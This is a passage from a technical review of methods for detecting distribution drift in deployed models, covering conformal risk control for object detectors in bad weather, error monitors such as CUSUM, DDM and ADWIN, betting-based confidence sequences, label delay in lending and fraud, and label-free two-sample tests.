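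The pricing rule doesn't limit misses by itself. The team plans to restore a limit by applying conformal risk control to λ. For each condition, it would calculate the lowest λ that keeps misses within the limit, and the system would use that value or the user's, whichever is higher. This would bring back the many false detections in conditions where the limit is hard to meet, and the system would again need to know the current condition.

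### How far the guarantee reaches

Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration images and the next image are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely. Splitting one dataset in half at random comes close to meeting this assumption. The DAWN results of 18.8% to 19.4% are about what the theory predicts for calibration sets of roughly 100 images, so they mainly confirm that the method works as intended on DAWN. They aren't evidence that the same thresholds would hold for fog images taken next winter in another city with another camera.

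*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the guarantee weakens when conditions change. Its bound adds a penalty based on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. For 100 independent calibration images, each at a distance of 0.01 from the new conditions, the bound on the expected loss rises from 20% to about 22%. At a distance of 0.1, it is about 40%. Clear and densely foggy images are so easy to tell apart that their distance is close to 1, so the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

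Farinhas and colleagues also give recent calibration data more weight. In their simulation with two abrupt changes, this reduced the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6%, just under the 20% limit. But the simulation supplied correct answers continually, and a car on the road rarely gets them so soon.

Using separate thresholds also requires the system to recognise the weather while driving, and the camera-based methods that the YOLOv8x team tried could not reliably identify fog. A system that can't distinguish rain from fog can use the lower of the two thresholds, which keeps misses within budget in both conditions but may add many false detections. Becker and colleagues instead estimate the best threshold from a single image, without identifying the condition. Across 18 clean and degraded conditions, their method raised the average F1 from 0.641 with a fixed threshold to 0.660, close to the 0.662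 possible with the best threshold for each condition. But it did slightly worse than the fixed threshold in synthetic fog.

Even when both assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only an average. If a model misses 14% of objects on each of nine drives in thin fog and 60% on a tenth in dense fog, the average is 18.6%, which meets the budget. Sandireddy observed such an imbalance between types of image. With thresholds set to detect 95% of all images with fire or smoke, both models detected only about 91% to 92% of those with smoke alone, although smoke is often the first sign of a fire.

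Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a variant that limits how often the loss is large. Developers could apply it to whole drives by calculating one miss rate per drive and requiring

(number of calibration drives over the limit + 1) / (number of calibration drives + 1) ≤ permitted share.

With 100 calibration drives and a permitted share of 10%, at most nine drives may exceed the limit. If the next drive is exchangeable with them, its probability of exceeding the limit is at most 10%. Frames from the same drive no longer have to be exchangeable with one another, but developers need many separate drives in each kind of weather, which could take several winters to collect for fog.

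## Detecting drift when the correct answers become known

A threshold that developers chose before release stays safe only while conditions resemble those in the calibration images. The most direct way to check whether it is still safe is to compare the model's predictions with the correct answers as they arrive. Correct answers are rarely available for vehicle camera images, so researchers developed these methods mostly on models that use tabular data. A grid operator measures the true electricity demand within hours of the predicted time, but a customer may take weeks to report a fraudulent card payment, and a lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower repays.

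An error monitor turns each prediction into a number x once its answer is known. For a yes-or-no prediction, x is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right. For electricity demand, x can be the size of the error in percent. The monitor then looks for a lasting rise in x. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) describes this as a direct way to catch drops in performance, but one that depends on having the correct answers. According to Bayram and colleagues, the main advantage of error monitors is that they react only when performance suffers, so they ignore harmless changes in the data. An alarm doesn't reveal the cause, because real drift, virtual drift and a broken data feed can all raise the error rate.

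### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", stores a single number S, which starts at zero. After each case it computes

S = max(0, S + x − baseline − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The baseline is the error rate measured before release, and k is an allowance for small increases.

Suppose the baseline is 10%, k is 0.05 and h is 5. Each error adds 0.85 to S and each correct prediction subtracts 0.15. While the error rate is 10%, S loses 0.05 per case on average and stays near zero. If the rate jumps to 30%, S gains 0.15 per case on average, and the alarm comes after about 33 cases. With these settings, chance alone causes a false alarm roughly every 2,300 cases. Raising h to 10 doubles the delay to about 67 cases but increases the average gap between false alarms to almost 200,000 cases.

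CUSUM depends on an accurate baseline. If a small test set gave a baseline error rate of 10% but the true rate was always 16%, S would rise slowly and set off an alarm without any drift. CUSUM also responds poorly to increases smaller than k. At an error rate of 14%, S still falls on average, so only a chance run of errors would trigger the alarm.

The Page-Hinkley test replaces the baseline with the average of all errors so far. It stores this average, a running sum m and the lowest value M that the sum has reached:

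m = Σ (xᵢ − average up to case i − k), with an alarm when m − M > h.

Users don't need to know the normal error rate in advance, but slow drift also raises the average that new errors are compared with, which makes the drift harder to detect. Suppose a demand model's average error is 2% at release and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month. After a year the error is 3.2%, but the average since release is 2.6%. If k is 1 point, the gap of 0.6 points is too small to raise the sum, although the error has grown by more than half. If CUSUM used a fixed baseline of 2%, the gap would be 1.2 points and the sum would rise.

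### DDM

DDM, the Drift Detection Method, needs no baseline either. It stores the number of cases i and the error rate p since its last reset, and computes the standard error

s = √( p(1 − p) / i ).

It also remembers the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, p_min and s_min. There are two alarm levels:

warning: p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min
drift: p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min.

After a warning, the program starts to collect recent cases. If the error rate then reaches the drift level, the program trains a new model on those cases and resets the counts. DDM suits models that keep learning from each case after predicting it, a procedure that Cabrera Martin and colleagues call test-then-train. The error rate of such a model should fall while the data are stable, so a clear rise may indicate drift.

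After 1,000 cases at an error rate of 10%, s is √(0.09/1,000) = 0.0095, and the alarm line is 10% + 3 × 0.95% = 12.8%. Suppose the error rate then jumps to 30%. After 104 more cases, the model has made about 131 errors in 1,104 cases. Now p is 11.9% and s is 1.0%, so their sum has just crossed the alarm line.

After 10,000 stable cases, the alarm line is lower, at 10.9%, but the alarm takes about 310 cases to go off because the new errors are averaged with the 10,000 earlier cases. For this jump, the delay is roughly three times the square root of the number of stable cases, so after a million stable cases it would be about 3,000 cases. A slow drift is even harder to detect, because each new case changes the average so little.

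Luck at the start can instead cause a false alarm. DDM usually waits for 30 cases before it can raise an alarm. A model with a 10% error rate has a 4% chance of getting all 30 right. Then p_min and s_min are both zero, so the alarm line is also zero and the first mistake counts as drift.

### ADWIN

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed a way to stop old data from diluting new data. Their algorithm, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent cases whose length adjusts to the data. After each case, it considers the ways of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. If the average errors of the two parts differ by more than a bound ε, it raises an alarm and drops the oldest data until no split exceeds the bound. The original bound is

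ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), where n = n₀ + n₁ and m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁).

The user chooses δ, which limits the probability of a false alarm at any one step. For two halves of 500 cases and δ = 0.002, m is 250 and ln(4 × 1,000 / 0.002) is 14.5, so ε = √(14.5/500) = 0.17. If the error rate was 10% in the older half, it has to reach 27% in the newer half to trigger an alarm.

Storing every case would take too much memory. *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* describes the usual solution, which groups cases into buckets of exponentially growing size and keeps only each bucket's sum and variance.

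The table compares the delays after the same jump from 10% to 30%. The figures use expected error counts and ignore chance.

| Method | What it stores | Delay after 1,000 stable cases | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM (k = 0.05, h = 5) | one sum | 33 | 33 |
| Page-Hinkley (same k and h) | average, sum and lowest sum | 34 | 34 |
| DDM | case count, error rate, lowest level | 104 | 308 |
| ADWIN (δ = 0.002) | window, in buckets | 226 | 215 |

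These numbers show that ADWIN benefits slightly from a long history, because more old cases make the older average more precise. They can't be used to rank the methods, since each setting produces a different number of false alarms. ADWIN's main weakness is detecting small changes. Under the original bound, it needs two halves of about 48,000 cases each to detect a rise from 10% to 12%. A later bound in the same paper uses the variance of the errors and needs less than half as many.

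### Why repeated checking causes false alarms

A statistical test's 5% false alarm rate applies to a single check. If a team runs the test on fresh data every month for 20 months, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. If each check instead uses all the data collected so far, the checks overlap and the probability grows more slowly, but it keeps growing.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) measured this effect in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. They generated sequences of up to 1,000 yes-or-no values with a true average of 0.6 and calculated an ordinary lower confidence limit, which should exceed the true average only 10% of the time. The limit met that error rate when they checked each sequence once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of sequences in which it had been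 too high at least once soon rose well above 10%.

One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks. For a total of 10%, check number i might get 0.1 × 6 / (π²i²), because these shares add up to 10% over infinitely many checks. The hundredth check gets 0.0006%, so it needs very strong evidence. This method doesn't account for each check reusing most of the previous data, and in the same study it gave much looser limits than a method designed for continuous monitoring.

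That method is a confidence sequence, a series of ranges that has a stated probability of containing the true value at every moment, however often anyone looks. One way to build it is to bet against a claim. Suppose the claim is that the error rate is at most 10%. A program starts with 1 unit of play money and, after each case, multiplies it by

1 + λ × (x − 0.10).

With a stake λ of 2, each error multiplies the money by 2.8 and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the program makes no profit on average. By a theorem of Jean Ville, the probability of ever reaching 20 units is then at most 1/20. The program can therefore check after every case and reject the claim once it has 20 units, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

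To find a lower confidence limit, the program bets against every possible error rate in the same way. The limit is the smallest rate it hasn't yet rejected.

### An alarm only for harmful drift

Many drifts do little damage, so Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the model's risk has risen by more than a tolerance that the user sets in advance. Risk here means the average loss, such as the error rate, and the loss must have a known maximum. The test has three steps. First, it calculates an upper confidence limit U on the original risk from labelled cases held back before release. It then updates a lower limit L on the average risk since release, using a confidence sequence. Finally, it raises an alarm when

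L > U + tolerance.

An alarm is unjustified if the risk hasn't risen by more than the tolerance, even if drift has occurred. Such an alarm requires at least one of the two limits to be wrong. If U has at most a 2.5% chance of being too low, and L has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being too high, the chance of ever raising an unjustified alarm is at most 5%. The data may keep changing in any way after release, as long as the cases are independent. Users can also set the tolerance as a percentage of the original risk or fix an absolute limit.

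In one test, researchers added three levels of synthetic fog to small photographs and monitored a classifier that returns a set of possible labels for each. In clear images, the set was meant to leave out the correct label at most 10% of the time, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Only the densest fog consistently set off the alarm. Fog did less harm with larger sets, designed to leave out the correct label only 5% of the time. Whether weather is harmful can therefore depend on how a model's output is used.

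An older method, conformal test martingales, measures evidence against the claim that the data have no drift at all. In a comparison with this approach, the older method missed a harmful shift that was present from the first case, because a stream that starts in bad conditions and stays there looks stable. It also gave similar results for a slow drift that harmed accuracy and one that didn't.

Because the test is cautious, it can miss a rise in error that exceeds the tolerance. With 1,000 labelled cases from before release, the margin between the measured risk and U was about 2.5 percentage points in the researchers' simulations. Suppose a model had the same margin, a measured error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points. The alarm would sound only if L exceeded 17.5%. An error rate that settled at 16% would be above the intended limit of 15% but would probably never trigger the alarm. More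 labelled cases before release would narrow the margin.

Averaging since release also has DDM's dilution problem. If the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% after 1,000 cases, the average takes another 333 cases to pass 15%. If the jump comes after 10,000 cases, it takes another 3,333. The lower limit takes even more cases to pass 15%.

### Testing the current risk, and testing with few answers

*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) applies the betting method to the current risk instead of the average since release. It tests the claim that the expected loss at every step, given everything observed so far, is at most a fixed limit. This also removes the assumption that cases are independent.

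Dilution can still occur, because a long stable period uses up the play money. With a stake of 2, a program that starts when the error rate jumps to 30% reaches 20 units after about 20 cases. If it first goes through 100 cases with exactly 10 errors, its money shrinks to about 0.00006 units, and it then needs about 84 cases after the jump to reach 20. Timans and colleagues prove more generally that the worst-case delay grows the later the change occurs. They reduce the problem by adjusting the stake to recent results, so that the program bets little or nothing while the error rate looks acceptable. Using only a sliding window of recent cases speeds up the response further, but they warn that it also raises the risk of false alarms.

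One experiment tested ways of detecting drift on a classifier of satellite images, trained on the first 11 years of a 16-year series and monitored as land use changed over the remaining five. A plain running average of the losses raised some alarms too early. Among the methods that kept false alarms under control, the betting test detected the drift soonest. The setup assumes that each correct answer arrives before the next prediction, which rarely happens in fraud detection or credit scoring.

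Another way to shorten the delay is to restart the test regularly. A program can start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. The newest tests then leave out the old stable data, which would delay an alarm, but the guarantee against false alarms becomes much weaker. With a 5% error level, the average time to a false alarm is only guaranteed to be at least 20 steps, though it may be far longer in practice. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) analyses a related procedure for harmful shifts and finds that the expected delay is shorter when the risk increases more.

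Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, deal with a shortage of correct answers. They keep the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas but let a second model guess the missing answers. A few true answers then correct the guesses:

estimated risk = risk according to the guesses + average (true loss − guessed loss) on the cases with true answers.

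Suppose the error rate calculated from the guesses is 12% on the unlabelled cases. On the labelled cases, the same calculation gives 13%, but the true error rate is 18%. The calculated rate is 5 points too low there, so the corrected estimate is 12 + 5 = 17%. Because the true answers correct the bias, the guarantee holds even if the second model is poor, and bad guesses only delay the alarm.

The reported gains are modest. In an experiment with one true answer and 15 unlabelled images per step, the risk of an image classifier passed the limit at step 600. The new test raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for the version that used only true answers. The team allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in most experiments, and allowing a smaller chance would lengthen both delays.

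### Answers that arrive late

Label delay adds to the time before an alarm. Suppose a fraud model handles 5,000 payments a day and correct answers arrive after 60 days. By the time the answer for the first affected payment arrives, the model has judged 300,000 more. The model handles the 310 cases DDM needs to detect the drift in only an hour and a half, so a faster drift detector would barely shorten the wait.

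This changes when the monitor tracks missed frauds, which are much rarer. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, a model that approves every payment misses every fraud but has an overall error rate of only 0.1%. A useful monitor must therefore track the share of frauds missed. With five frauds a day, 310 cases take 62 days to collect, and the total delay is about four months. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* calls error monitoring impractical where label delays are considerable and refers to methods that monitor the inputs or predictions instead.

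Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their test to accept answers in delayed batches, but each batch must represent all the cases from its period, and early answers often don't. Suppose a bank grants 1,000 loans in January, and 20 borrowers have defaulted by June and 60 by the following January. In June, a monitor that counts only loans with a known outcome would record 20 defaults and almost no repayments. A monitor that counts all the remaining loans as good would report a default rate of 2%, a third of the eventual 6%. Either method can raise false alarms or hide real drift.

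The simplest solution is to group cases by the date of the decision and wait until every case reaches the same age, perhaps 90 days for payments and a year for loans. For an earlier signal, a lender can compare defaults after six months with those of previous loans at the same age. This works only if the timing of defaults hasn't changed.

### Answers known only for some cases

A lender must grant a loan to learn whether the borrower repays it, and a bank may never find out whether a payment it blocked was legitimate. The model's decisions therefore determine which of its errors become visible, a problem known as selective labels.

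Suppose a lender grants 8,000 low-risk loans with a default rate of 2% and 2,000 medium-risk loans with a rate of 8%. The overall default rate is 3.2%. If the lender stops granting medium-risk loans, the rate drops to 2%, although no borrower has changed. A monitor could wrongly flag this as drift. It could also miss real drift if medium-risk applicants became more reliable, because the lender would have no repayment data for them.

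No alarm formula can replace missing answers. When some answers are missing, the guarantees of Podkopaev and Ramdas, and of Timans and colleagues, cover only the cases with known answers. The correction by Zhang and colleagues requires the labelled cases to come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones, so using granted loans to correct guesses about rejected ones would violate that requirement.

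A lender can get some of the missing answers by approving a small random share of the applications it would normally reject. If it approves 1% of 5,000 rejected applications, it gets 50 loans, each representing 100 applications. So few loans give only a rough estimate of the default rate. If 7 of the 50 borrowers default, the 95% interval runs from 7% to 26%. The experiment also costs money and may harm borrowers who can't repay, which limits how many such loans a lender can responsibly grant.

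Vehicle fleets face the same problem if engineers label only the images recorded before a driver braked hard, because those images contain hazards that someone noticed. Labelling a random sample of images from each kind of weather every month would give a less biased estimate of the miss rate, although the sample would contain fewer dangerous scenes.

### Seasonal errors that look like drift

Electricity demand depends on the weather, and so do the errors of the models that predict it. Suppose a model's average error is 2% in May and 4% in January, every year. An alarm set at 3.5% would go off every January but miss a 3% error in May, which is 50% above normal. Dividing each month's error by the usual error for that month solves this. A January error of 4.4% then gives a ratio of 1.1, and the 3% error in May gives 1.5. The usual values should come from several years of data, since some winters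 are milder than others.

Errors also cluster in time. During a three-day cold spell, a model may underestimate demand for 72 hours in a row. ADWIN's bound treats these as 72 independent cases. If the correlation between the hourly errors is 0.5, the formula for correlated pedestrians in the same scene gives an effective sample size of only about two. Averaging the errors by day or by weather event makes false alarms less likely. The test by Timans and colleagues doesn't require independence, but it may still raise an alarm during the cold spell. That alarm would be formally correct because the current risk is above the limit, even if it returns to normal a few days later.

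Automatically updating the baseline to follow the seasons can make drift harder to detect. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, point out that a growing reference set takes in data from after the change, which weakens later evidence of drift. They keep the reference set fixed. For seasonal data, a fixed set has to include every season.

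In lending, a change in the number of events can also look like a failing model. When mortgage rates fall, many borrowers refinance and repay their old loans early. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates this general wave from a change in the model's ability to tell which loans will be repaid early. The probability of early repayment in a given month is modelled as

P = σ(α + β × score),

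where σ converts log-odds into a probability. A refinancing wave raises α for all loans, while β measures how strongly the score is linked to the outcome. If exactly one of two loans, A and B, is repaid early, the probability that it was A is

e^(β × score A) / ( e^(β × score A) + e^(β × score B) ),

which doesn't contain α. If A's score is higher by 1, the probability is 73% when β is 1 and 50% when β is 0. Xu's test applies the same idea to all the loans in a month, taking the number of early repayments as given.

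Xu applied it to a sample of 1.3 million American mortgages. AUC, the usual measure of ranking quality, is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a loan that was repaid early than to one that wasn't. For a model retrained every January, simulations with a constant β reproduced 70% of the monthly variance in AUC between 2016 and 2025. The interval is wide, from 48% to 100%, but much of the apparent variation in quality probably came from chance and from changes in the loans and the number of repayments.

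The link between scores and outcomes wasn't completely stable either. For a model left unchanged since 2015, a test for any change in β raised an alarm in April 2018, suggesting that the link had weakened. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the same test raised a false alarm in fewer than 2% of simulations over the whole period with β fixed at its original estimate. A separate test for whether β had fallen below a set tolerance raised no alarm. The two results are compatible, since a real change can be too small to matter. Xu recommends correcting the predicted level if α has changed and reviewing the model itself if β has fallen too far.

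## Detecting drift without the correct answers

A car that fails to detect a pedestrian usually gets no correction afterwards, so a fleet operator often has only the images and the model's outputs to monitor. Without waiting for labels, the operator can compare recent images with older ones, look for changes in the outputs, or try to estimate the model's accuracy. Each method depends on assumptions that the operator can't confirm from unlabelled data.

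### Comparing two windows of inputs

A two-sample test checks whether two windows of data differ by more than chance would explain. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares several such tests on images.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test works on one number per case, such as an image's average brightness. If F(z) is the share of cases with a value of at most z, the test statistic is the largest gap between the two windows:

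D = max over z of | F_old(z) − F_new(z) |.

Suppose 30% of the old images and 50% of the new ones have a brightness of 90 or less, and the gap is no larger at any other value. Then D is 0.20. For windows of n and m independent cases, the difference is significant at the 5% level if D exceeds about

1.36 × √( (n + m) / (n × m) ).

An image needs more than one number to describe it. With K numbers, testers can run a separate test on each and report drift if at least one result is significant at the 0.05/K level. This is the Bonferroni correction, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5% or less. For 32 numbers and two windows of 1,000 images, it raises the required distance from 0.06 to 0.085.

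Separate tests can't detect a change in how the numbers relate to one another. If bright images used to have high contrast and now have low contrast, the distributions of brightness and contrast may each stay the same. Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares all the numbers together. It starts with a similarity between two cases,

κ(a, b) = exp( −‖a − b‖² / σ ),

which is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as the distance ‖a − b‖ grows. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between the cases. The test statistic is

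MMD² = average κ within the old window + average κ within the new window − 2 × average κ between the windows.

If the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.12. To find out whether chance could produce such a value, a program pools the cases from both windows, splits them at random and recalculates MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. If only 10 of the random splits give 0.12 or more, the p-value is about 1%. This permutation test assumes that without drift, any case could equally well have been in either window. The test is slow because the number of pairs grows with the square of the window size. Rabanser and colleagues ran it on at most 1,000 new images.

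Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. Testers train it on half of each window and measure its accuracy on the other half. Without drift, it should be right about 50% of the time. On 1,000 held-out images, half of them old, an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. D3 works this way, and according to Gower-Winter and colleagues it was one of the two best label-free drift detectors in a recent benchmark. With video, all the frames from one drive have to go in the same half. Otherwise, the classifier can score well by recognising a street it saw in training.

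The classifier also picks out the images that look most typical of the new window. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling these and testing the deployed model on them. If the model does badly, the drift is probably harmful. Its accuracy on these images is a poor estimate of its overall accuracy, however, because they are the ones least like the earlier data.

### When a significant difference is too small to matter

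In a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, two windows of 1,000 cases differ significantly at a distance of about 0.06, and two windows of 100,000 at about 0.006. If brightness has a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 40 steps out of 255, these distances correspond to shifts in the average of about 6 steps and 0.6 steps. A shift of 0.6 steps is very unlikely to affect an object detector, but it would trigger an alarm in a large fleet that compares windows of 100,000 cases.

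A small distance isn't always harmless, though. If 0.6% of the images change from clear weather to dense fog and the rest stay the same, D is at most 0.006, but the model may miss most of the cars in those foggy images. Even if 5% of the images become foggy, D is at most 0.05, which a test on two windows of 1,000 images would usually fail to detect. The p-value is therefore a poor basis for an alarm, since it can lead to both false alarms and missed harmful changes. Operators could instead base the alarm threshold for D on how much it usually varies between comparable months, and separately check the most unusual images.

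The formula also assumes independent cases, but video frames are not independent. Suppose 1,000 frames come from 15 short sequences, with a correlation of 0.3 within each sequence. By the formula used earlier for pedestrians in the same scene, the frames contain about as much information as 48 independent ones. The limit for two such windows should be roughly 0.28. A program that uses a limit of 0.06 would raise an alarm almost every time the car turned into a new street.

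The measured change also depends on where the windows begin and end. Gower-Winter and colleagues illustrate this with a stream whose average rises steadily from 0 to 10 over the period. Comparing the first half of the period with the second gives averages of 2.5 and 7.5, so the measured change is half the real one. Shorter windows at the two ends would have averages closer to 0 and 10 but would contain fewer cases.

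### The method from American Express

Banks have so many transactions that a permutation test on all of them would take too long. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, a June 2025 paper from American Express, split the data into batches to save time. Their method uses three sets of equal size: training data T, reference data R from the same period, and new data N. It divides each set into n batches and calculates, for each batch number i,

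dᵢ = distance(Tᵢ, Rᵢ) − distance(Tᵢ, Nᵢ).

Without drift, the two distances should be equal on average. The method then applies a paired t-test,

t = average of d / (standard deviation of d / √n),

and raises an alarm if t is far from zero, beyond about ±2 for 100 batches. Users can choose any distance. The test assumes that the batches are independent and that n is large enough for the average of d to follow a bell curve.

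The team tested it only on simulated data with injected drift. Each case had 100 normally distributed features, and the team ran each setting 100 times. All methods had false alarm rates between 3% and 6%. The table gives the share of drifts missed when each drift was at its largest. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another distance between distributions.

| Method | New cases used | Averages up by 0.04 standard deviations | Variances up by 10% | Correlations up from 0 to 0.08 |
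|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov, each feature | 87,900 | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| MMD in batches | 10,000 | 1% | 8% | 3% |
| MMD with permutations | 100 | 84% | 89% | 89% |
| KL in batches | 10,000 | 91% | 0% | 0% |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests missed nearly all changes in correlation, as expected from tests that examine one feature at a time. KL divergence, computed in batches, found those changes but missed most shifts in the averages. A user who doesn't know which kind of drift to expect would need more than one distance measure.

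Batches did better than permutations largely because they used more data. Tan and colleagues gave every method roughly the same amount of computation, which was enough for 10,000 cases in batches but only 100 with permutations. That comparison is fair for a bank short of computing time, but it doesn't show that batches would do better with equal data.

The same paper illustrates the sample-size problem. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests detected a shift of 0.01 standard deviations in every run with 87,900 new cases, but missed it in 91% of runs in a second experiment with 5,000 cases. Few models would perform noticeably worse after such a small shift, so detecting it more often isn't necessarily more useful.

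In that second experiment, the team also trained a small neural network to combine the p-values of four tests, using past cases in which the user knew whether drift had occurred. It was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 57.5% for KL alone. However, the training examples contained exactly the same kinds and sizes of drift as the evaluation data, which an operator could rarely arrange.

### Drift in the internal features of image models

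Pixels are a poor input for these tests because an image has millions of them and most of their variation is irrelevant. Researchers usually compare internal features instead, which are the numbers a network computes shortly before its final answer. Rabanser and colleagues got their best results by testing the outputs of a trained classifier. In their main experiments, they created the drift themselves by adding noise to small photographs and handwritten digits, transforming them, or removing examples of one class. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeats these experiments with 10%, 50% or 100% of the images altered.

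Reducing an image to fewer numbers can also hide drift, because many different images produce the same numbers. Rabanser and colleagues consider such hidden drift unlikely unless someone causes it deliberately.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested shift detection on natural differences between datasets. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial images and applied them to two others, using only the classes the collections shared. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a small image network, fell from 98.2% to 84.4% on the harder collection, and that of ViT-B/16, a larger network, fell from 98.8% to 91.5%. The researchers then compared features from windows of 16, 32 and 64 images with features from the original collection.

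Larger windows generally improved the detection rate. In the paper's example, the Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the gaps between two distributions instead of taking the largest, had a consistently high detection rate even with windows of 16 images. A test based on the Hellinger distance missed the drift in most windows of that size. The detection rate counts only windows with drift, so it doesn't measure how many false alarms a test would raise in ordinary use. Almansour and Tonguz also acknowledge that the collections differ in place, camera and season at once.

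They also tried to recognise single images from the new collection. This would be quick enough to raise an alert during a drive, but drift that is obvious across a window of images can be very hard to detect in one. The best method scored a new image higher than a familiar one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At a true-positive rate of 95%, the methods had false-positive rates of 83% to 88%.

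### Watching the model's outputs

Outputs are easier to store than images, and a change in them is more likely to affect the driving software. Operators of an object detector can track the number of boxes per image, the share of each class and the distribution of scores. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test works for scores. For classes, the usual choice is the chi-squared test,

χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count,

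where the expected counts assume the same class shares in both windows.

Suppose an object detector draws 1,000 boxes in June and labels 100 of them as cyclists, then draws 1,000 in January and labels 20 as cyclists. If the share of cyclists were the same in both months, the expected counts for each would be 60 cyclists and 940 other objects. The χ² statistic is 56.7, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84. The test can't distinguish between a month in which fewer people cycled and one in which the model stopped recognising cyclists in the snow.

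Testing predicted classes for drift has a theoretical basis. Suppose the class frequencies change but each class looks the same as before, and the model's pattern of errors makes it possible to calculate the true class frequencies from the predicted ones. Any drift then also changes the distribution of predictions. Fog violates the assumption that each class looks the same, because it changes how cars look, but Rabanser and colleagues found that the approach often worked even when this assumption did not hold.

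Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, developed two drift detectors for wireless systems. The first, CFPT, trains a small tree-based classifier for five rounds on the original labelled data. The deployed model then labels the new cases, and CFPT keeps only the labels with a score of at least 0.9. It trains a copy of the small classifier on them for another five rounds and calculates

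U = average over the rounds of | F1 on original data − F1 on new data |.

The first method raises an alarm if U exceeds 0.5. The idea is that the new data are harder to learn if they differ from the old data or if the deployed model has labelled them badly. The second method, TabAutoDrift, doesn't use the deployed model's labels. It first trains a neural network to learn the structure of the new data without labels, then measures how this affects training on the original data.

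The team tested both on two real datasets with injected drift.

| Task | Batches with drift | Batches without | CFPT | TabAutoDrift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a device from Bluetooth signals | 10 | 20 | found 8, no false alarms, F1 0.88 | found 9, no false alarms, F1 0.94 |
| Finding faults in wireless links | 5 | 3 | found 5, no false alarms, F1 1.00 | found 4, 1 false alarm, F1 0.80 |

F1 here combines the precision and recall of the alarms. The perfect score comes from only eight batches. With five drifts found out of five, the 95% interval for the detection rate is 57% to 100%. Even in the larger test, zero false alarms in 20 batches is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%.

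Tziouvaras and colleagues created the drift by mixing in data from locations or faults that were absent from the training data. This new data made up 10% to 55% of each affected batch. The Bluetooth measurements came from both spring and winter, but the researchers didn't test the change of season as drift. They compared their methods with DDM and other error monitors, which they ran on the model's lack of confidence because they had no true errors. Those monitors scored lower, but this is weak evidence of how well they work with real labels.

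### Harm without an alarm, and alarms without harm

Suppose a model estimates the legal speed limit from street images, and 30% of the images show town streets without a sign. The model correctly answers 50 km/h for these. Overnight, the government lowers the default limit in towns to 40 km/h. If the model was right about every image before, its accuracy drops to 70%. The distribution of images, P(X), is unchanged because the streets look the same, but the distribution of correct limits for a given image, P(Y|X), has changed.

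No label-free monitor can detect this. Such a monitor calculates its alarm from the new images, perhaps after passing them through one or more fixed models, so the probability of an alarm depends only on P(X) and stays the same if P(X) does. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate will still raise an alarm in 5% of windows after the change, however large the windows are. This includes monitors that use confidence or disagreement between models, because both depend only on the images.

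With weather, the opposite failure is more common: the test raises an alarm although the model performs as well as before. Suppose rain darkens every image, so the distance between dry and wet windows is close to 1, but the object detector misses 10% of objects in both. A two-sample test will correctly raise an alarm every time it rains, though nobody needs to do anything. Faster R-CNN came close to this in the 2019 study by Michaelis and colleagues, where it kept 99% of its score on the rainy images of BDD100K.

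Even if both P(X) and accuracy change, unlabelled data may not determine how much accuracy the model has lost. Suppose a model labels a road icy if it looks shiny. In the test data, half the roads are icy, and 90% of the icy roads and 30% of the others look shiny. So 60% of all roads look shiny, and the model is right 80% of the time. In a later month, only 36% of roads look shiny.

The same change in the images can have different explanations, and the model's accuracy depends on which is true. If the mix of road surfaces changed but a shiny road is as likely to be icy as before, the accuracy is 83%. If ice became rarer, on only 10% of roads, but icy and ice-free roads each look the same as before, the accuracy is 72%.

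*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without restrictions on the model, its accuracy after the drift can be determined only if the assumptions about the drift, together with the old labelled data and the new P(X), leave exactly one possible P(Y|X). Therefore, no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of drift.

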